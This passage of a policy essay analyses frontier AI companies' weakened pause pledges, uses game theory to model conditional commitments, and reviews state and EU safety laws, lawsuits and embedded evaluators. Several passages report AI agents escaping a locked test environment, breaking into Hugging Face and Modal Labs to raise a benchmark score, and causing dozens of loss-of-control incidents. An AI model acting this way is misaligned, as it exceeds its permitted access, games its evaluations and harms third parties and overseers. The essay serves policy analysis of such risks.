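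The known delays lasted only weeks or a few months and ended when the company was satisfied. Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would abandon promises that threatened the business, but no company has yet tested that prediction by pausing long enough to let a rival take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI also didn't need anyone's permission to end these delays. A company that waits by choice can stop whenever it likes, without having to explain why a promise to wait for particular safeguards no longer applies.

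Unlike in the other cases, the loosened wording probably did affect what the company had to do in the November case. The change made no difference with Mythos, because neither the remaining duty to delay nor its conditions about competitors covered hacking. But when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for faster research, those conditions had replaced a promise about safeguards. Any effect of the weaker pledges on conduct is most likely to appear first in the November case.

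Outsiders may have trouble seeing whether the companies' conduct weakened. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an earlier review of how it had assessed the risk of misalignment, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right in April to ask for an outside review of each Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August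 one.

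## Whether a pledge that depends on rivals can still restrain anyone

Anthropic and OpenAI still promise to hold back some dangerous models, but how far they must do so now depends partly on what their rivals do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) object that this lets strict rules lapse whenever "competitors do not apply similar practices". By contrast, Gallagher argues that Anthropic's old policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". A simple example from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when each complaint is right.

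### Two companies and four outcomes

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, has one serious rival, Birch. Both are about to train a model that may be dangerous, and each can pause or continue. The table gives each company an invented score for each outcome, based on both profit and safety. Higher scores are better.

| Alder | Birch | Prisoner's dilemma (Alder, Birch) | Assurance game (Alder, Birch) |
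|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Pauses | Continues | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Continues | Pauses | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Continues | Continues | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder does better by continuing, whether or not Birch pauses. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Birch pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch continues. Birch is in the same position, so without a pledge they both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

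In the assurance game, a joint pause is worth 5 and racing ahead alone is worth 3, so each company now prefers to pause if the other does, but still prefers to continue if the other continues. Without a pledge, the result depends on how likely each company thinks the other is to pause. If Alder thinks Birch will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 5p on average and continuing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Alder should therefore pause if p is greater than 1/3.

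Suppose Alder makes a unilateral pledge and keeps it. In the assurance game, Birch sees that Alder will stop and prefers to stop too, so both stop. In the dilemma, Birch takes the lead and gets 5, while Alder gets nothing.

A conditional pledge can do better than a unilateral one. Alder promises to pause for as long as Birch does, and to resume if Birch continues. Even in the dilemma, Birch must now choose between a joint pause worth 3 and a race worth 1, so it pauses. Alder's unilateral pledge failed there because Birch had nothing to lose by continuing.

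But Birch must be able to trust the promise, since in the dilemma Alder would gain by breaking it once Birch had stopped. And if each company promises only to match the other's pause, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their word. One of them has to go first, or they have to agree to stop at the same time.

### What the companies can see of each other

Suppose Birch announces a pause but secretly keeps training, and Alder has a probability q of finding out in time to resume. In the dilemma, cheating gives Birch 5 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, an average of 5 − 4q, while an honest pause gives it 3. Birch therefore does better by cheating if Alder would catch it less than half the time. In the assurance game, Birch gains nothing by cheating, but inspections can still give Alder the confidence it needs to stop.

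The outcome also depends on what Alder does when it can't tell whether Birch has stopped. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it can continue when it is uncertain. If Alder follows the same rule, Birch has to prove that it has stopped. In the dilemma, Birch gets 3 if it pauses and Alder accepts the proof, 0 if it pauses and Alder doesn't, and a certain 1 if it continues. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if Birch has more than a one-in-three chance of convincing Alder. A company that keeps its work secret could fall short of that threshold even if it had stopped.

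Such proof is hard to provide. Anthropic points out in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. The computing equipment also has many other uses. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has suggested that American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test each other's models before release. This testing could reveal a dangerous product, but not a rival's secret training run.

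*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A company that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. For a conditional pledge, it is therefore more useful to know whether a rival has stopped than how close it is to winning.

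### Which game describes the industry?

The usual answer is in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described much the same pressure, writing that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

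In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, a company that pauses alone gets the worst result, so it is under pressure to continue if its rivals do. The games differ in whether it would still want to continue if its rivals stopped. Anthropic's June essay supports both answers. The company says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as a company in an assurance game would. But it also warns that the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

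Fear of a disaster can turn the dilemma into an assurance game even if the commercial rewards stay the same. Suppose that if either company continues, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that takes 30 points from each, even if one had paused, for an average loss of 3 points each. Continuing alone is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from a joint pause. Pausing alone is worth −3 and racing together −2, so each company wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster exceeds about 7%.

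People who agree about the competition can still disagree about the pledges, partly because they differ on how likely a disaster is. Those who think one is likely expect companies to welcome a joint pause, so that one company's decision to stop could lead the others to stop too, while those who think the danger is small expect rivals to take advantage.

The example also assumes that two companies racing are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 10% to 15%, racing together would be worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. Pausing alone, at −3, would then be slightly better, and a company would have a selfish reason to stop racing regardless of what its rival did.

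Real companies also differ more than Alder and Birch do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A joint pause that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader more than it benefits a company trying to catch up. And if some rivals would prefer a race even to a joint pause, as Karnofsky suspects, a conditional pledge gives them no reason to stop, and only a change in the rewards or penalties could give them one.

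### How the accepted risk could climb

FLI's reviewers fear that conditional clauses encourage "a collective race to the bottom". To see how this might happen, suppose Alder and Birch each accept a 1% chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and each allows itself 10% more risk than its riskiest rival. Birch moves to 1.1%, Alder responds with 1.21%, and after n moves the accepted risk is:

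1% × 1.1ⁿ

The risk passes 2% on the eighth move and 10% on the 25th. If each company revises its rules twice a year, the risk doubles in two years and grows more than tenfold in a little over six. With four companies taking turns, this takes about half as long. No single revision looks reckless, because each company is only slightly less careful than its competitors.

OpenAI's exception for rivals does not permit this, because the company must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose Alder and Birch adopt a similar rule, and each accepts at most 90% of the risk that its riskiest rival does. If a careless third company, Cedar, accepts a 5% risk, Alder and Birch can raise theirs from 1% to 4.5%, but no further unless Cedar accepts more. A single careless company is still enough to make both lose most of their original caution.

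The limit also depends on accurate measurement. Suppose Cedar doesn't exist, and Alder and Birch each overestimate the other's risk by 20%. If each accepts 90% of the risk it estimates for the other, it accepts 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the other's true risk. The accepted risk rises by 8% with each move and doubles after about nine moves, even though each company believes it is the safer one. Such errors are likely when companies keep their safeguards secret, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to overestimate its rival's risk. OpenAI's promise to announce any use of its exception helps, because the rival could dispute the estimate.

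OpenAI's other main condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is more important for some dangers than for others. If Cedar's model already explains how to make a known pathogen, a second model with the same information may add little. But if the danger is that people lose control of a model, each new model could cause its own disaster. Suppose the risks are independent, Cedar accepts 5%, and four other companies accept 1% each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

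1 − (0.95 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 9%

If the four move up to 4.5%, it becomes:

1 − (0.95 × 0.955⁴) ≈ 21%

Each of the four is still safer than Cedar, but together they have more than doubled the total risk. OpenAI's condition would rule this out if it were applied honestly. The marginal risk argument is therefore much weaker for loss of control than for misuse that another model already makes possible.

Anthropic relies more on procedure, such as requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve decisions based largely on marginal risk. These bodies could stop the rise in risk, but they are not required to at any fixed level.

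Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in that practice. This may work for testing or transparency, which a company can copy without falling behind in the race, but a long pause would set a company back far more than losing a few recruits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic tries to set this example from the front of the race, which encourages others to race too, a tension Amodei acknowledges.

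### The calls for a coordinated pause

Anthropic published its conditions for a pause on 4 June 2026. Several well-resourced companies at or near the front of the field, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic said it would do research and "take actions" to help build such a system. It said it expected to join a pause if the system existed, but did not promise to.

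FLI complains that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate. Anthropic had said in its essay that any credible pause would have to answer these three questions, but it left them open. A company could therefore say it supports a pause and still reject every proposal for one.

OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report the day before Anthropic's essay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but within a week its chief executive and chief scientist had moved closer to Anthropic's position. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate action against catastrophic risk, including "slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say when that would be, which countries would have to take part, or what OpenAI would do in the meantime. They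 also set the goal of building an automated AI researcher, which they think they need to make enough progress on safety.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause, under conditions that FLI describes as similar. Test results from the standards body he proposed in July could help determine when a pause was necessary, but companies would still have to agree on which results should make them pause.

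The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has a more complete proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to current, safe AI. This at least sets a condition for ending the halt, although someone would still have to judge when it had been met. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats even Anthropic's proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argues that the race can't slow down.

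### Should someone have moved first?

FLI is right that no company offered to stop. How serious a failing this was depends on whether the companies were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, one believable promise to stop could have been enough to persuade the others to stop too, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would have given a rival the lead. Anthropic takes the second view in its June essay, arguing that a pause by one company would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

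That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it does not excuse leaving the terms of a joint pause undefined. A company in that dilemma could still name the rivals that would have to stop, the evidence it would accept and the date on which it would stop with them. It would lose little if the rivals refused, and they would find it much harder to claim that nobody had asked them.

OpenAI paused some training that summer after its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The Rundown AI (2026) treats the pause as evidence that a single company can hold back, but considers restraint across competing companies a harder problem. OpenAI paused to fix its own security, so the episode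 is a poor test of whether rivals would respond to an invitation to stop.

### From a pause to a speed limit

After June, more company leaders supported slowing down, though their proposals moved away from a full stop. In their July statement, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need to pace it" with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the statement.

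Altman had also proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to advanced models and markets as leverage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If such a forum enforced a pause, it could change the payoffs. With a 3-point penalty for continuing in the original dilemma, the payoff for continuing alone would fall from 5 to 2, and for continuing together from 1 to −2, so pausing would be better whatever the rival did. But the forum would have to be willing to punish the largest companies, including those that had helped to set it up.

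In September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan in three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators employee-like access to their work.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
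- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, whatever its rivals did. That step does not slow anything down, but it could make a company's claims easier to prove, since a rival is more likely to believe an outside evaluator than a press release. Altman and Musk responded favourably to the plan. Altman accepted that emphasising safety more would involve a trade-off, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

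On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the nearest thing to a joint agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. Basu mentions no duty to slow down or pause. The accord could make it easier for companies to check on one another, but it does not reduce their incentive to continue development.

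No Chinese company signed the accord, though Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The American companies were also struggling to agree. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

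On 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In June, the company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Amodei now proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic took a small step towards it alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

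A company that makes this first move gives up only two weeks, so it risks little if nobody follows, and it can give up more if others do. Companies that don't trust each other enough for a full pause could work towards one this way.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei is proposing to slow down to 85. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and probably less, because other research would continue in the meantime. The law that Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days each time, or roughly 12 to 18 months over six generations.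 Amodei had written in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, so the legally required waits might add enough time to matter, but the voluntary ones would not.

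## Whether law and outside checks can hold companies to their word

Amodei's speed limit is still a proposal. The laws passed so far let each company write its own safety framework but require the company to publish and follow it. A company that breaks a published promise can face a penalty, but it can avoid one by rewriting the promise first.

### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the law does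 not define that term.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act also gives a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, the power to write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

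Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed the same week the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Index. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates final passage, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

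These audits check whether companies comply with "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could report that Alder, the invented company, had ignored its promise to pause, but would have nothing to report if Alder had never made that promise.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to Zhu, companies that sign the Code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

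The Code also contains something close to a pause pledge, because signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. xAI made a very similar promise in its June 2026 framework and may well have taken it from the Code. But each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | When a company changes its framework | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
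|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Similar to California | Department of Financial Services | At least $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Independent auditor and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
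| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Write a changelog and send the update to the AI Office within five business days | AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Law firms describe New York's penalties differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, while Cooley lists penalties among New York's additions to California's model.

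None of the three state laws forbids a company from weakening its framework. Suppose Alder's filters are three months late and its framework says it "must pause". On 1 March it changes this to "may pause", and on 2 March it launches the model. It has until 31 March to publish the new wording and its reasons. At launch it must summarise how it followed its framework, but that summary would cover the new version.

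Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind and Meta also issued the latest versions of their safety commitments after the law took effect. The law, which was not designed to prevent such revisions, did not stop any of them.

The laws limit one argument that companies make about rivals. In the Illinois bill, information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Alder could point to a textbook that explains the same pathogen, but not to Birch's model. But the rule only defines which risks a framework must cover, so Alder could still give itself an exception for when rivals are careless, as OpenAI has.

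### Alleged breaches and the size of the fines

Within six weeks, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI rejects the group's reading of its framework.

Before 2026, such a dispute could damage only a company's reputation. Now a court could decide what the framework means, but only if the attorney general sues, because SB 53 does not let watchdogs or customers do so. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether the company had properly applied similar safeguards to models it used internally, Fortune reported.

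xAI may have broken a simpler rule when it removed its numerical limits on 30 June 2026, a change for which Zhu found no published explanation. If removing the limits was a material modification, xAI should have published a justification by 30 July. The lack of a definition gives xAI a possible defence, though it is hard to see what would be material if this was not.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. If Alder earns $500 million a year, roughly the minimum for the law to apply, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of its annual revenue. If waiting three months for its filters cost Alder 1% of the roughly $125 million it earns in that time, it would lose $1.25 million, more than the fine.

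A state could allege several violations at once, and an official finding that a company broke its safety rules might drive away customers or investors. But the fine itself would do little to deter a company that stood to gain a lead over its rivals.

### Have companies become more open about changes?

Zhu's study gives an early indication of whether the duty to justify changes has worked. Its strict measure counts a change as silent unless the company clearly announced it. On that measure, 60% of changes (92 of 153) were silent before SB 53 took effect and 67% (160 of 239) afterwards. On the lenient measure, the share rose from 23% to 35%.

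These figures cover only three revisions before the law and five after it, too few to show that the law had any effect. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. On the strict measure, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The rest of the difference comes from comparing OpenAI before the law with Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver after it.

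The comparison also leaves out five revisions made after the law took effect. Anthropic made four of them and provided marked-up comparisons, and xAI made the fifth in June without explanation.

The explanations the law requires can omit specific changes to a company's promises. A justification like Anthropic's for version 3.0 can leave many changes unlisted. The EU's changelog requirement is not much stricter, because a line such as "we made the safeguard requirements less prescriptive" describes how a framework changed without identifying any promise.

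### A duty to list every change

Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Alder's entry might read: "Section 4: 'must pause' is now 'may pause'. Weaker." Anyone could check the entry against the old and new texts. Zhu thinks a marked-up comparison would also meet the requirement.

Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 shows what such a rule would add. The revision materially changed five of the policy's commitments. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison that displayed all five changes, along with two written summaries. On the strict measure, someone who read only the summaries would have missed two of the changes.

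Even with the marked-up comparison, readers could not tell from Anthropic's documents whether those two changes had made the policy stronger or weaker. One concerned how Anthropic uses feedback from its own staff on its Risk Reports. So a comparison alone might not achieve everything Zhu wants, and a company should probably also have to say whether each change strengthens or weakens the policy.

A list would be especially useful to the Illinois auditors, because an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current framework will not notice a promise that the company deleted the month before. The European AI Office could start one without any new law by comparing versions, since it already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code.

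The companies would still decide which changes were material and whether each one tightened or loosened the rules, so they could hide one important loosening among fifty trivial edits or call it a clarification. A list of changes also can't stop a company from weakening its rules. But it would take very little work, because the people who revise a framework already have both versions, and it would make a false account much easier to expose.

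### Does the law reward vague promises?

If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might break. xAI dropped its measurable limit on lying six months after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

Anthropic is a better test because it now has two separate documents. It issued its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. If California can enforce only the compliance framework, Anthropic could break a promise in its scaling policy without violating its duty to follow the framework.

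If the objection is right, the enforceable document should be vaguer than the voluntary one, and in at least one place it is. In version 2.2 of the scaling policy, Anthropic planned security audits that it expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments, checks on a sample of its security controls, and regular attacks by outside experts with strong industry reputations. The closest surviving promise Zhu found is in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", a standard that almost any outside review would satisfy.

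Anthropic has also changed its compliance framework, issuing four versions in about seven months. On 2 March 2026 it revised the risk levels in all four categories the framework covers, and on 24 July it changed the threshold for automated AI research to match the one it had adopted in its scaling policy sixteen days earlier. Anthropic keeps a changelog, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so outsiders had no way to check its description of the changes.

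One reply is that a vague promise with legal force may be worth more than a precise one without it. Anthropic faced no legal penalty for deleting its detailed audit plans from the scaling policy, but it must honor the vaguer promise for as long as that promise stays in the compliance framework. Anthropic also went slightly beyond California's law by promising a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days of any material update.

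Zhu's figures so far give little support to the objection that SB 53 pushes companies to weaken their promises. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. If the objection were right, the share should have risen, though with so few revisions a real effect could easily be hidden.

Regulators can also demand more detail. California and Illinois already list topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. But a company only has to describe its approach to each, which it could do in general terms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. New York's regulator could set the level there by writing rules. If neither state demands more detail,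 the objection will become stronger as companies learn how little they need to promise.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

Consumer-protection law is another way to hold companies to their word, because it covers what they tell the public in any document. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

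About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27.

OpenAI has not yet presented its defense in court. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

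California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations in other ways, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. But the most important part of the case is probably the request for an order making OpenAI change its practices. Such an order would bind the company even if it later rewrote its framework.

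Getting evidence is difficult even for a state. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California's laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the complaint, he accuses the company of responding with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

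The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, began its own inquiry in the summer. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

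Laws against deception work best when a company leaves a promise in place and secretly ignores it. If Alder tells customers that it never releases a model without filters and then does so, it has misled them. If it announces beforehand that it has dropped the promise, a deception case is much harder to make. Anthropic's long public explanation of version 3.0 therefore gives it some legal protection. These laws discourage dishonesty about safety more than they discourage weakening commitments, and a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less.

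On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, asking for a halt to further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which AI agents allegedly entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

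If the nonprofits won, all five companies would have to stop at once, so none would need to fear pausing while the other four continued. Chinese developers could carry on, however. Unlike the attorney general, private groups that sue under this law must also show that they lost money or property. Even if the nonprofits can show this, a judge may hesitate to order a halt that no legislature has voted for.

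### Evaluators inside the companies

Lawsuits usually come after the damage, but an evaluator working inside a company might notice a broken promise before a release. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

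In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

These arrangements let outsiders see parts of the companies' work that they could not see from published frameworks. But comparing the evaluators to bank examiners is too generous, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only report what it finds. Permitted redactions can also remove a lot, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. And if OpenAI asked for a delay and an evaluator agreed, the public might not learn of a problem until after the model was on sale.

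The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July could give testing more authority. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which has power because most brokers must join it to do business with the public. It can fine or expel them, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. If AI companies could leave their own body whenever they disliked a result, it would have little more authority than other evaluators.

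A shared body of the kind Google has discussed with Anthropic and OpenAI could also let the largest companies write standards that suit them and burden smaller rivals.

It could still make conditional pledges more effective. Anthropic's remaining duty to delay depends on evidence about its rivals, and testing every company's safeguards in the same way could supply that evidence. Anthropic would then find it harder to cite uncertainty as a reason to continue.

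### The case for keeping frameworks voluntary

Opponents of binding rules argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good ones. Ziosi partly agrees, warning that a premature law could lock in policies that don't work, while a late one could leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi sees SB 53 as a way to avoid both risks, because companies choose their own methods and the government checks their claims. People who favour fully voluntary frameworks think even this goes too far, since a company that fears a penalty may be slower to replace a rule that no longer makes sense.

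Companies may also promise more when falling short is not illegal. If states could fine Anthropic for missing the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it might set easier ones. Keeping a voluntary document alongside a legal one, as Anthropic does, is a sensible way to keep goals ambitious, but it also lets a company decide which of its promises are legally enforceable.

Another worry is that established companies will use regulation against competitors. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it called for a stronger version that would require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert told Fortune that this might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.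 A rule can still be good if a company supports it for selfish reasons, but this risk is a reason to look closely at who would bear the rule's costs.

The Trump administration objects mainly to having different rules in different states. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws altogether, Cooley reported. For now that objection is weaker for frameworks than for other AI rules, because New York and Illinois copied so much from California that a company could probably use one document in all three states.

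The history of the pause pledges weakens the case for voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs in 2025, before any of these state laws took effect, so they risked no fine. But rules like the current binding ones would have required them only to publish and explain the new wording. To hold a company to a promise to pause, a law would have to restrict when the company may withdraw the promise, or directly require it to pause. If Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them, American companies will no longer even have to explain such changes, except where the European rules apply.
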